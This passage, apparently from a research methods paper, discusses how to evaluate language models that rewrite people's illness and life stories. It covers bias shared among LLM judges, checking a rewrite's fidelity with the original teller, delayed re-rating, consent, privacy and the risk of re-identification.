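Using one model to grade another is cheap, but the two may share preferences. Park and colleagues reduced this risk by never letting a model judge its own family's output, but that wouldn't help with a preference that all the families share. In the round-trip test, scorers from two companies showed almost identical patterns of bias, with a correlation of 0.994. If every judge treats a lesson as a natural ending, they may all miss a lesson that a model added.

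Disagreement between judges can be informative. In the news stories, pairs of judges disagreed 66 per cent of the time when a possible distortion of responsibility concerned the perpetrator, compared with 3 per cent otherwise. Three of the researchers then relabelled 50 disputed cases. They often agreed on whether the text had changed something, but not on whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the change. On 18 cases where the judges had split over whether the change was justified, the researchers' agreement was slightly below chance.

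A life-story test can avoid part of this problem by having coders judge whether the doctor has disappeared from the account and separately asking the teller whether that matters.

Fidelity should be checked with the teller, even when a model's ratings agree with those of experts. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures* (Bonanno, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how stressful American veterans had found the return to civilian life. On 20 transcripts, its ratings correlated at 0.96 with the average of ten experts' ratings. Across the larger sample, they correlated at 0.70 with the veterans' own ratings of how difficult the transition had been. Stress and difficulty are not quite the same thing, and people use rating scales differently, but part of the gap may be experience that was not evident from the transcripts.

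Gemini also described the stories of veterans with little stress as redemptive and those of veterans under high stress as contaminated. No human coders checked these themes independently, and Bonanno accepts that the themes could come from the model's training instead of the interviews. Anyone using a model to code redemption would face the same doubt, so people need to code a sample first.

### Tellers who change their minds

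A teller's judgment of a rewrite may change for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Someone who reads a well-written account of their illness may be flattered, tired of checking, or persuaded. In the study of constructive rewrites, people found the new versions closer to the person they hoped to be, so a teller could adopt a lesson the model suggested and sincerely call the rewrite faithful.

Evaluators should check both whether each rewrite says what the teller meant at the time and whether the teller agrees with it now. A rewrite that fails the first check but passes the second has changed the framing in a way the teller welcomes. That may be a good outcome, but a measure of fidelity should still record the change.

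Asking tellers again two weeks later would show whether their judgment of the model's version lasts. Some tellers should also reread their own unaltered accounts after the same delay and say whether they still agree with them. If a third no longer do, a similar change among those who read a model's version need not be attributed to the model.

Tellers are also poor at noticing what a rewrite leaves out. They should judge the rewrite twice, first on its own, as they would in ordinary use, and then after seeing a list of the statements it omitted or added. The difference between the two judgments would show how many changes tellers accept only because they have not noticed them.

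### Consent and privacy

Accounts of illness and loss contain some of the most private information people have, often about relatives and doctors who never agreed to take part. Bonanno's participants learned before their interviews that researchers might analyse the transcripts with machine learning. Researchers who test rewriting should also tell participants which companies will receive their accounts, how long those companies will keep them, and whether they may train models on them.

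Keeping accounts away from commercial services, as Subbiah and colleagues did, would leave out the popular chatbots that tellers use. A tester could instead run everyone's account through models on a private computer, and send accounts to commercial services only with the tellers' separate permission. Tellers who give that permission might have less sensitive stories, so the tester should compare their results on the private models with everyone else's.

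Removing names may not be enough to hide who wrote an account. When Wigler and colleagues gave models a story and five personality profiles stripped of biographical details, two of the models picked the right profile about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Models had written those stories to fit the profiles, so real accounts would probably be harder to match. But illness stories also contain rare diagnoses, dates and family circumstances. Changing these details protects the teller but can also alter the account, so the teller should approve the disguised version before anyone rewrites it.

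Taking part could also distress tellers, as when a bereaved person reads a rewrite in which they forgive someone they haven't forgiven. Researchers should tell people beforehand that some versions may be wrong or upsetting, and let them stop without losing their payment. Tellers should also be able to withdraw their accounts afterwards, although nobody can guarantee that a company will delete every copy. The researchers could publish the prompts, the coding rules and the counts for each account without publishing the accounts themselves.
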